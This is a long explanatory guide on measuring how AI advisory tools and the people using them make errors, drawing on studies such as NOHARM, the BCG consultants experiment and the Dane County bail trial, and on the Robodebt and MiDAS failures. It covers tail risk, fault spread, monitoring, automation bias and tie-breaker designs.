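Tool B is cheaper on average, but Tool A's loss is almost the same every year, so the insurer can budget for it or correct it by subtracting a known bias. Tool B costs nothing in most years and at least £500,000 in nearly one year out of five. A large insurer might reasonably prefer Tool B, but a bad year could bankrupt a small one. A comparison should therefore report the loss in bad years as well as the average.

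The insurer can learn little about bad years from ordinary tests. A test of 200 random claims has a 0.4% chance of including one of Tool B's errors, and the insurer would need to see about 150,000 claims without one to be confident that these errors are as rare as the table assumes. It will learn more by writing test cases that would be very expensive to get wrong. It can also limit the damage, for instance by requiring a second signature on any payment above £50,000.

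### Grading the harm in medical advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded language models' medical advice by how badly each mistake could hurt the patient. They adapted 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across them. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A model made an error of commission if it recommended an action rated 3 or less, and an error of omission if it left out one rated 7 or more. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated the recommended action 1 or the omitted action 9.

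The December 2025 version of the study tested 31 models, which made severe errors in about 9% to 22% of cases. Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors. A reader who checks only what a model recommends will miss most of these, because an incomplete plan can look complete.

The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that always offered reassurance. It made 29 severe errors, about one in each of 29 cases. The two models with the most severe errors, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, made about 40 each, but in no more than 22 cases. They therefore made more severe errors than the imaginary adviser but put fewer patients at risk. An organisation should usually count both errors and patients at risk, since a second severe error on the same case may add little harm.

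A 2026 version of the study, which included newer models, found severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing led to severe errors in 37% of cases, up from 29% in the earlier version. The grading had presumably become stricter, so comparing error rates between the two versions doesn't show how much models improved.

Wu and colleagues also gave 30 of the cases to ten internal medicine physicians, who could use the internet and reference works but not AI. On a safety score that gave more weight to severe errors, the best model beat the physicians by 9.7 percentage points, and the physicians beat the weakest models by 19.2. Whether a hospital made its patients safer or less safe would therefore depend on which model it bought. The comparison somewhat overstates the best model's advantage, because the researchers picked it from 31 after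 seeing the scores. The physicians were also generalists answering questions that other generalists had found hard enough to send to a specialist.

The 2026 version added a randomised experiment in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but they often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model.

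These figures describe the harm that could occur if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, not the rate of actual injury. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it.

The choice of severity weights can also change which tool looks better. In the 2026 version, a moderate error counts 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe error 24 times as much. The researchers chose these numbers because the ranking of models stayed stable around them, not because anyone had measured the harm. Suppose one adviser makes 100 mild errors and two severe ones, and another makes 20 mild and six severe. With a weight of 24 for severe errors, the first scores 148 and the second 164, so the first is better. With a weight of 12, the scores are 124 and 92, so the second is better. An organisation that uses someone else's weights should check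 whether different weights would change its choice of tool.

### How far one fault spreads

Some errors have a lasting cause, such as a misunderstanding of one clause in a policy. The damage from such a fault depends on how many cases it affects each day and how long it lasts. Suppose twenty handlers at an insurer share 400 claims a day equally, and a fault spoils 10% of the claims exposed to it. If one handler has the fault, it spoils two of that handler's 20 claims a day, or 180 in 90 days. If the fault is in a tool that all twenty handlers follow, it spoils 40 claims a day. The insurer would have to find the tool's fault within 4.5 days to keep the damage to what the handler's fault does in 90.

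The tool may be no worse on average than twenty handlers, because each handler can also develop a fault. If the tool and each handler develop one fault every ten years, and each fault lasts 90 days, the handlers have two faults a year between them and the office loses 360 claims to them. A fault in the tool loses 3,600 claims, which also averages 360 a year. The tool's losses are concentrated in occasional bad years, but its average would be lower than the handlers' if the insurer found its faults sooner.

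An organisation has a good chance of detecting a fault in a shared tool sooner than one handler's repeated error, because the tool's fault affects more claims. If a handler spoils two claims a day, the tool spoils 40, and one spoiled claim in 100 leads to a complaint, the first complaint arrives after about 50 days for the handler and 2.5 days for the tool. But somebody has to recognise the pattern. If each complaint goes back to the handler who dealt with the claim, twenty people may each correct what looks like an isolated slip.

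Faults spread fastest when nobody approves the output. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes an American retailer where an employee had automated customer emails. A mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. An electronics company advertised a leading product at an 85% discount for three hours because of a similar mistake, and more than 700 customers ordered it. Both stories come from an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, who did not name the businesses.

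### Robodebt and MiDAS

Official reviews have documented two government systems whose faulty automation affected many thousands of people. Both systems applied fixed rules and made decisions automatically, so they show how one fault spreads but not how AI advice goes wrong.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. It relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry published by APRA, the country's financial regulator. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and assumed that she had earned it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the half of the year when she worked, and nothing in the half when she claimed benefits. Averaging credits her with $500 every fortnight, so her truthful reports of zero income look false and the system bills her for benefits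 she was entitled to. An expert who advised the inquiry explained in The Conversation that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for students or people without standard full-time hours.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

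Public criticism of the scheme was heavy by the end of 2016, almost three years before it stopped. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous appeals. But each successful appeal cancelled only one person's debt and left the rule in place for everyone else. Other people could not respond to the letters because of disability, distress or disadvantage. The New Daily describes evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Most of the damage therefore came after people had found the fault, because nobody with the power to stop the scheme did so.

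In Michigan, the state unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to decide that people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review found 93% of the computer system's decisions were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in a later review of fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had checked in 2017. The two reviews looked at different batches, so we cannot combine the rates.

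Staff were slow to stop MiDAS partly because no one had to review a fraud finding before it took effect. The software sent questionnaires to the people it suspected, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. People could miss the deadline for an appeal without knowing they had been accused. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, therefore wanted the state to re-examine every case instead of waiting for appeals.

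Appeals also reveal only the errors that hurt the person appealing, because someone whose penalty is too low has no reason to complain. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that state auditors later found the agency had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time and had not programmed MiDAS correctly. The agency may have missed $840 million in penalties.

### Repairing software and changing people

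One advantage of a shared fault is that the organisation may need to repair it only once. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) that algorithms often do harm because people build them badly, but that faults in algorithms are easier to find and fix than those in human psychology. They made a similar argument in 2018 with Jon Kleinberg and Cass Sunstein.

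Racial discrimination in hiring is easier to detect in a screening tool than in human recruiters. An auditor testing a tool only has to change the applicant's race on the files and run them again. To find discrimination by recruiters, researchers have to run elaborate experiments with fictitious CVs. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that little has changed in the two decades since the results of such experiments became widely known.

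Ludwig and Mullainathan also describe a tool they helped build for New York's bail courts. The city's previous tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of White defendants. The new tool, which the city adopted in November 2019, recommended release for 83.9% of Black defendants and 83.5% of White defendants, partly because the city chose more lenient cut-offs. Judges still made the decisions, and despite the nearly equal recommendations, their release rate was three percentage points higher for White defendants than for Black defendants.

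This supports the claim that software is easier to change than people, but it also shows how long an organisation can leave a fault uncorrected. New York had used the old tool since 2003. Many hospitals kept the original version of Epic's sepsis tool for years after a better one came out. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that its ageing system and dependence on a supplier had affected its ability to make necessary changes.

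An organisation can repair a tool quickly only if it has kept the right records and put someone in charge:

- **Logs.** For each case, the organisation should store the facts the tool received, its version and instructions, its recommendation and the final decision. It can then rerun past cases on the corrected tool and find the people whom the fault affected, which it cannot do with a handler's past judgments.
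- **Outcome data.** Without later outcomes or independent reference answers, nobody can tell whether the repair worked. A log shows what the tool recommended, not whether the advice was good.
- **A responsible person.** Someone must have the authority to suspend the tool and the duty to correct past decisions. In 2020 Australia agreed to cancel every debt that relied even partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but only after the scheme had run for more than four years.

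Language models are harder to repair than formulas. Most organisations can change only the model's instructions, which may not fully correct an error. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who had written a CV removed only about a quarter of its preference for its own writing. Eric Bradlow of the Wharton School told Fortune (2026) that people can tell an AI agent what to do differently after a mistake, and that the agent should not then repeat it. That may be true when a developer retrains the model. An organisation that changes the instructions should rerun its test cases, as it would after an update.

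### Who answers for a mistake

Business leaders disagree about who should answer for an AI tool's errors. In a 2026 Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 of them, reported by Entrepreneur, about a quarter chose the employee who used the AI agent, a quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the supplier, and about as many were unsure.

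The split may exist partly because some companies have no clear rule, and not only because their rules differ. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, said that when he asked senior leaders about this, their most common answer was that they had never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese news report. The same survey found that 48% of managers let AI do work that a person approves, 35% use it for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act on its own with monitoring or sample checks. Most of these companies therefore have someone who could be blamed for approving a bad recommendation, even if that person had no way to spot it.

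Making the board responsible for AI risk does not ensure that staff know where to report a fault. TechRadar's *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* describes a survey of more than 3,000 business leaders by IBM, which sells AI systems. In that survey, 98% had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports a 2025 survey of 2,025 office workers, a third of whom had no idea whom to contact about an AI problem. The surveys covered different people, but both findings could be true of the same company. A handler there who notices a fault in the tool may not know whom to tell.

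How people think of the tool also matters. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which managers had 20 minutes to review documents. Some were told that an AI team member called Alex-3 had written them, and others were told that an unnamed AI tool had. The difference was small overall. Among managers whose companies already had "AI employees", those told about Alex-3 checked 16% less closely and shifted responsibility from themselves towards the AI. This result comes from one subgroup and needs repeating. People who judge a mistake from outside may do the opposite. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* reports research in which people held a human more responsible when the human's partner was an AI than when it was another person.

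A sensible rule is that responsibility should follow control. Donna Wilczek of the invoicing software company Basware says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". On this view, a handler answers for a claim she had the time and information to judge, while the executive who made the tool part of everyone's work answers for a fault no handler could have seen. Each tool also needs a named owner who can change or suspend it without waiting for the board.

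### What to monitor

A tool can become less accurate without anyone changing it, because the cases it handles change. This is called drift. If repair costs rise by 8% in a year, a tool that learned from last year's bills will set reserves too low. Comparing reserves with final costs will eventually reveal this, but claims can take months to settle, so the insurer should also watch the mix of incoming claims and the tool's recommendations.

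A simple daily count of the refusals a tool recommends can reveal a large fault. Suppose the tool normally recommends refusing 10% of 400 daily claims. With only random variation, the count will be between about 22 and 58 on almost every day. A fault that wrongly refused a tenth of the valid claims would raise it to about 76, and the insurer could notice this the same evening without knowing the correct decision on any claim. The count would miss a fault that refused valid claims and approved invalid ones in equal numbers.

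Updates need a separate precaution. The insurer can rerun its test cases and also give the new version to one of the twenty handlers for a few weeks while the others keep the old one. A new fault would then cause errors in two claims a day instead of 40.

Complaints should go to one person who sorts them by cause and can spot when many are similar. When an appeal succeeds, the organisation should also look for other cases that the same rule decided. However, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the tool works, as the unanswered letters in Australia and the low penalties in Michigan show.

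The insurer therefore also needs to re-decide a random sample of claims. As with reference answers, the reviewers should not see the tool's recommendation, or they may overlook whatever it left out. Suppose they normally disagree with the tool on 10% of claims. A new fault that caused errors in 10% of claims would raise this to about 19%. In a sample of 100, the insurer would find about 19 disagreements where it would normally expect 10, give or take three, which is enough to justify an investigation.

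If reviewers re-decide 20 claims a day, they need five days to collect such a sample, and the fault spoils 200 claims in that time. Re-deciding that many is about a full-time job for one handler. At five claims a day, they need 20 days, and the fault spoils 800 claims. The insurer can work out which rate is cheaper from the cost of a spoiled claim and its estimate of how often new faults appear. At either rate, it should re-decide a larger share of the most expensive claims.

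## Testing the decisions people make with the tool

An organisation that has measured its staff's errors and its tool's errors separately still doesn't know how many errors staff will make when they use the tool. Suppose claims handlers decide correctly on 80% of claims, a tool is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 68% of claims and both are wrong on 3%. Handlers who see the tool's recommendation could be right on anywhere from 68% of claims, if they always choose the wrong side of a disagreement, to 97%, if they always choose the right one. The final decisions are the ones that affect the organisation, so it has to test those.

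AI advice probably improves people's decisions on average. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) for this view, but adds that researchers still largely don't know when a person and an AI tool together will do better than either alone.

### Accepting right and wrong advice

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. A handler makes an error of commission if she acts on wrong advice, for instance by refusing a claim because the tool recommended refusal, although the file shows that the claim is valid. She makes an error of omission if she misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. People can also distrust a tool after seeing it make mistakes, and then they reject good advice.

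Two rates capture most of this. One is how often staff accept right advice when they would have been wrong without it (helpful acceptance, a). The other is how often they accept wrong advice when they would have been right without it (harmful acceptance, b). If h is the handlers' accuracy, t is the tool's, their errors are independent, and handlers never change an answer that the tool agrees with, then:

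Accuracy with advice = ht + h(1 − t)(1 − b) + (1 − h)ta

Suppose the handlers accept right advice 60% of the time when they would have been wrong without it, and accept wrong advice 30% of the time when they would have been right without it. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims.

| Before the handler sees the advice | Claims | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Handler and tool both right | 680 | 680 |
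| Only the handler right | 120 | 84 |
| Only the tool right | 170 | 102 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 866 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 86.6%, so the advice removes a third of the handlers' errors. But the tool alone would have been right on 85%, so the handlers add only 1.6 percentage points. If they accepted right advice only half the time, accuracy would be 84.9%, and the insurer would do slightly better to follow the tool every time.

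A manager might urge staff to trust the tool more, which would probably raise both rates. Each extra percentage point of helpful acceptance adds 1.7 correct decisions per 1,000 claims, and each extra point of harmful acceptance removes 1.2. More trust would therefore reduce errors here unless harmful acceptance rose much faster than helpful acceptance. If the tool were less accurate than the staff, the same advice could easily increase them.

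An organisation can measure how often staff accept right and wrong advice by having them record an answer, showing them the recommendation and letting them revise. The test needs many cases, because only those where the recommendation differs from the first answer count. In a test of 200 claims, a handler's first answer would differ from right advice on about 34 and from wrong advice on about 24, which leaves margins of error of 16 to 18 percentage points. Staff may also defend an answer they have written down more stubbornly than they would in ordinary work, where they often see the recommendation first.

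Errors of omission need to be counted separately, because staff may never judge a case that the tool does not flag. Suppose an insurer receives 200 fraudulent claims a year and its staff catch 60% of them, or 120. It buys a tool that flags half the frauds, and staff confirm all 100 of these. If they checked the unflagged claims as carefully as before, they would catch 60 more, for a total of 160. If they relaxed and caught only 10% of the unflagged frauds, the total would be 110, fewer than before the insurer bought the tool. A test limited to flagged claims would not detect this drop, because staff confirm every fraud that the tool flags.

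### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers asked 373 of them to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. These consultants received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4, then the most capable model available, would reach the wrong conclusion if given only the instructions and the documents.

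They assigned the consultants at random to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to write prompts.

| | Correct | Average time | Coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Setting aside chance differences between the groups, the fall from 84.5% to 70.6% means that at least 16% of the consultants who would have been right without GPT-4 were wrong with it. For those who also had the training, the figure is at least 29%. The training may have made people more willing to rely on the model, but chance could also explain the gap between the two GPT-4 groups.

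Business students and other consultants gave the coherence scores, rating how clear and persuasive each recommendation was without knowing the right answer. They scored the recommendations written with GPT-4 higher, even among the wrong ones. A manager who judges a report by how well it is argued may therefore find mistakes harder to spot once staff use a language model. Checking the conclusion against the interview notes would work better, but it takes longer.

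The other 385 consultants were asked to develop and market a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 finished more of the work, did it faster, and received quality scores about 30% higher than those without it. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the study by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, the weaker half of consultants improved by 31% and the stronger half by 11%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks that suit GPT-4 and tasks that don't a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

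A company cannot use the brand case to estimate how often advice will mislead its staff, because it was a single case and the researchers chose it because GPT-4 failed. Newer models may well solve it, and consultants now have more experience of language models than they did in 2023. The experiment is better evidence of how skilled people can respond to a plausible wrong answer, even in their own field and with their bonuses partly at stake.

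### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Staff who can refer doubtful cases to somebody else may stop doing so when a tool always offers an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. Each person answered six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some people could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it was nearly always wrong on these questions.

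In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult the model declined 6% of the time. The model sometimes failed to reply, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had generated beforehand. The figures were then 44% and 3%.

In the next experiment, people with access to AI answered correctly less often than people without it (10% compared with 28%), but their average confidence was higher (75.9 compared with 29.6). An organisation that reviews only low-confidence decisions would have missed most of these errors, much as it would have missed Jev's confident mistakes.

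Marcoccia and colleagues then tried paying people 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one. This had little effect on how often people declined to answer when the researchers mentioned the payments only once, at the start. In a further experiment, they reminded people before every question:

| | Declined, no payments | Declined, with payments |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 41% |
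| AI on request | 2% | 8% |

The payments also reduced how often people asked for advice, from 5.3 times out of six to 4.5, and raised the share of right answers among those with access to AI from 11% to 16%. The payments helped a little, but people with AI and money at risk still declined far less often than people with neither. The researchers expected AI to weaken the effect of the payments on how often people declined, but found no significant evidence that it did.

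In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. Without payments, people declined 35% of the time when they saw no advice and 1% of the time when they saw it. This result matters for software that displays a recommendation as soon as somebody opens a file, because staff see it even if they don't ask for it.

Participants in the film trivia experiments were trying to recall a detail, whereas a claims handler can look things up in a file. Relying on the advice would also have been reasonable if the model had usually been right. Several newer models often were right on these questions, although GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest one. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people's willingness to admit ignorance than about the total harm that advice causes.

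An organisation can test its staff by including some files that lack a document essential to the decision. Staff should ask for the missing document or refer the case. If they do so for 40% of such files without the tool and 5% with it, the tool is discouraging them from doing so, regardless of any change in accuracy on the complete files.

### When overrides help

The opposite risk is that staff override a tool that is right, as the managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study often seem to have done with the hiring test. In the earlier example, handlers override the tool on 152 of the 1,000 claims. They correct it on 84 and wrongly reject its advice on 68, a net gain of 16 right decisions. When both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overrides do more good than harm as long as more than half of them are right.

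*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) describes helpful overrides of an AI tool in a study with the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect need a closer look. At one point, the software was miscalculating some of the facts behind the score, including families' previous involvement with child welfare services. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, staff could still see the correct history in the county's data systems and had enough autonomy to act on it, so they made better-informed decisions than they would have made from the faulty scores alone.

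Unlike the people answering film questions, these workers had a separate, reliable source for the same facts. The county had also left them free to disagree with the score. If the screen had shown only the final number, or if managers had punished every departure from it, the workers would have had far less chance of correcting the fault.

An organisation can test how well its staff catch this kind of fault by putting a few wrong inputs into test files, such as an incorrect date of birth or a missing earlier claim, while leaving the correct information in the documents. It should also ask staff to record the reason for every override. After a year, it may find that overrides citing an error in the data are nearly always right and that overrides citing "experience" are right a third of the time. It could then encourage staff to override when they find a data error and require a second opinion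 when they cite experience.

Managers can learn little from a low override rate without such evidence. The tool could be excellent, or staff could have stopped reading the files.

### Randomising who sees the recommendation

A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether a tool improves decisions. The tool produces a recommendation for every case, but the decision-maker sees it in only half of them, chosen at random. The organisation then compares the decisions in the two halves.

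Selective labels are still a problem, because some decisions prevent anyone from seeing what would otherwise have happened. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that randomisation solves it for the comparison between people with and without the tool. They apply their method to bail hearings, where a judge either releases a defendant without payment or demands a deposit, known as cash bail. Suppose a trial produced these invented results for missed court dates:

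| | Judge alone | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released, attended court | 600 | 620 |
| Released, missed court | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The judge wrongly released 150 people without the tool and 140 with it. We cannot tell how many people received cash bail unnecessarily, because nobody knows which of them would have attended court if released without it. But the cases were split into two halves at random, so about the same number of people in each half would have attended if released. The judge released 600 of these people without the tool and 620 with it, so the tool prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions. It also prevented ten wrongful releases, which brings the total to 30 fewer errors per 1,000 cases.

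The method works only if the recommendation affects defendants' behaviour solely through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if a defendant behaved differently because the judge told him that the tool had classified him as high-risk. The method gives the difference in error rates but not the rates themselves, which still depend on N.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,891 cases. The tool combined the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the points-based score mentioned earlier, with a fixed formula that turned its scores into a recommendation. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge could not see it and in about 25% when the judge could. Showing the tool to the judge therefore influenced some decisions, but it did not significantly improve the judge's error rate for missed court dates,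 new crimes or new violent crimes.

The researchers could also put limits on how well the PSA would have done alone, although it never decided a case. The half of the trial where the judge did not see the PSA had 943 cases. The judge and the PSA agreed on 659, so those cases don't show which was more accurate. In 195 cases the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge released the defendant, so the outcome of release is known. In the other 89 the PSA recommended release but the judge imposed cash bail, so there is no way to tell which was right.

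Suppose that 150 of the 195 defendants attended court and 45 did not. The PSA would then have made 105 more errors than the judge on these cases. With the 89 unknown cases included, it would have made 16 more errors than the judge if it was right about all 89, and 194 more if it was wrong about all of them, so the judge does better across the whole range. The other half of the trial can narrow such a range, because the judge imposed bail against the PSA's recommendation less often there.

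The judge also did better in the real results. Using the PSA alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail and, for new violent crime, a significantly higher overall error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues weighted unnecessary bail from a hundredth as bad as a wrongful release to a hundred times as bad, and found no clear case at any weighting for replacing the judge with the PSA. They also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide from the same facts. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors.

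They then looked for cases in which showing the PSA would help. Their best rule for predicting new crimes was to show it only for defendants with fairly high risk scores and a warning of violence. This would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases, all from one county, so they are weak evidence about risk scores elsewhere. They still show why a company should run such a trial before paying for a tool. The judge was already more accurate than the PSA, and the PSA's scores changed only about one in twenty of the judge's decisions. A company in the same position would pay for the software and the staff time without getting noticeably better decisions.

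### How the effect changes with use

The Dane County trial alternated between showing and hiding the PSA, so the judge's experience with it could have affected decisions in the cases where it was hidden. An earlier analysis of the trial found no evidence of this, but the researchers acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect an effect. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 reports of randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use.

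Suppose an insurer measures its handlers' accuracy six months after introducing a tool, and gets these results:

| Handler's experience | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Has never had the tool | 80% |
| Is using it for the first time | 84% |
| Has used it for six months | 81% |
| Used it for six months, now works without it | 77% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each of which is a difference between two of these figures:

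- The **immediate effect** is what the tool does for someone who has never used it: 84 − 80, or +4 points.
- The **habituation effect** is what six months of use adds or takes away: 81 − 84, or −3 points.
- The **global effect** is the difference between always and never having the tool: 81 − 80, or +1 point. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The **skilling effect** is how past use changes people's unaided work: 77 − 80, or −3 points. A negative figure means that people have lost skill.

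A one-day test would show the gain of four points, and the insurer would expect far more from the tool than it will get. A trial that randomised claims could mislead in the same way. If each handler had the tool for half of her claims, and habituation and loss of skill were then half as large, she would be right on 82.5% of claims with the tool and 78.5% without it. The trial would again show a gain of four points, although giving everyone the tool for every claim would gain only one. Part of the apparent benefit would arise because the handlers had become worse at assessing claims without the tool.

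To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of cases. Some handlers always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it partway through, at different times. With five time periods, this requires at least ten handlers, one for each pattern, and many more for a precise answer. A small office can instead give the tool to a random half of its staff and compare them with the rest after a few months. This measures the global effect, which matters most for the decision to buy, but doesn't show what causes it.

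If a tool makes people's decisions worse at first and better later, the organisation should let them practise on old cases before they use it on real ones. A shrinking benefit is harder to interpret, because staff may have begun either to accept all of the tool's advice or to ignore it. The organisation can tell which has happened from the rates of helpful and harmful acceptance, which both rise if staff accept everything and both fall if they ignore the tool.

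Habits can change quickly. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people judged ten practice puzzles and then ten test puzzles, usually in little more than half an hour. Those who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, needed less evidence in the second set than in the first. This did not happen to people who had no AI, or to people whose version of the tool helped them explore the evidence but recommended nothing. Withholding the recommendation may therefore protect people's standards of evidence, but people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with the exploratory version, compared with 28.9 seconds with the plain recommendation.

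Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that the tool does not change during the trial. They regard many language-model tools as outside the method's scope, though changing behaviour is a concern for those tools too. A company running a six-month trial of a language-model adviser should use a single dated version throughout, if the supplier allows it.

### A second person as tie-breaker

An organisation can also use a tool without showing its advice to anyone. Berger and colleagues call one such procedure the hybrid confirmation tree:

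1. A person and the tool each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, the organisation accepts that answer.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without the tool's advice, and settles it.

In the earlier example, the first handler and the tool are both right on 680 of 1,000 claims and disagree on 290. If all errors are independent, the second handler is right on 80% of those 290, or 232, which brings the number of correct decisions to 912. The table compares this with the alternatives, including one that uses no tool and calls in a third handler whenever the first two disagree.

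| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human judgments per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One handler | 80% | 1 |
| Tool alone | 85% | 0 |
| One handler with advice | 86.6% | 1 |
| Two handlers, with a third if they disagree | 89.6% | 2.32 |
| One handler and the tool, with a second handler if they disagree | 91.2% | 1.29 |

The tie-breaker method does better than advice here because staff only have to be good at judging claims, not at recognising good advice. To match this method, a single handler who still accepted 30% of wrong advice would have to accept about 87% of right advice when she needed it.

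Berger and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten existing collections of decisions, which contained more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrests. The tie-breaker method was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points across all the data.

The gain came from people's reluctance to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker agreed with the AI 71% of the time. Advice worked better when the AI was wrong. People who had been right then kept their answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers chose the right answer only 47% of the time, presumably because cases that mislead the AI are often hard for people too (the error correlation discussed earlier).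 The tie-breaker method still did better overall because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

The example is less impressive at these rates. If the handlers and their tie-breakers behaved like the people in Berger and colleagues' data, accuracy would be 83.4% with advice and 85.7% with the tie-breaker. The tool alone, at 85%, would be more accurate than the handlers with its advice and almost as accurate as the tie-breaker method. An organisation should measure how often its own staff are right on the disputed cases before it relies on the 91.2%.

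The tie-breaker method usually still did better when the AI's advice came with an explanation or similar help. It was clearly better in 11 of 16 such comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three were from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right only 51% of the time at this task, so a second person's tie-breaking vote was close to chance. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, while the tie-breaker method would have reached only about 70% even if the errors had been independent.

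The method's results also depend on who breaks the tie. In the five collections where the same people worked both with and without advice, the method did better than advice when the tie-breaker was an average or strong performer, and slightly worse when the tie-breaker was weak. Weaker staff gained most. With a strong tie-breaker, their cases were decided correctly 17 percentage points more often than when they received advice. An insurer could therefore have junior handlers judge every claim and keep its best handler for the disputed ones.

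Berger and colleagues combined judgments that people had already made separately, so nobody in the study worked under this procedure. In a real office, first handlers might take less care because they know a colleague will settle any disagreement, and tie-breakers would know that every claim they receive is disputed. The method suits choices between two options, such as paying or refusing a claim. With three suppliers to choose from, the second person might pick the one that neither the first person nor the tool had chosen.

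The extra staff time can be considerable. The first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. In the example, the insurer pays for 290 more reviews per 1,000 claims, which comes to £4,350 if each costs £15. If errors are independent, the method prevents 46 more errors than advice does, at about £95 each. At the rates that Berger and colleagues observed, it prevents about 23 more, at nearly £190 each. The method would save money for an insurer whose typical error costs £500, but would cost more than it saved if a typical error costs £50.
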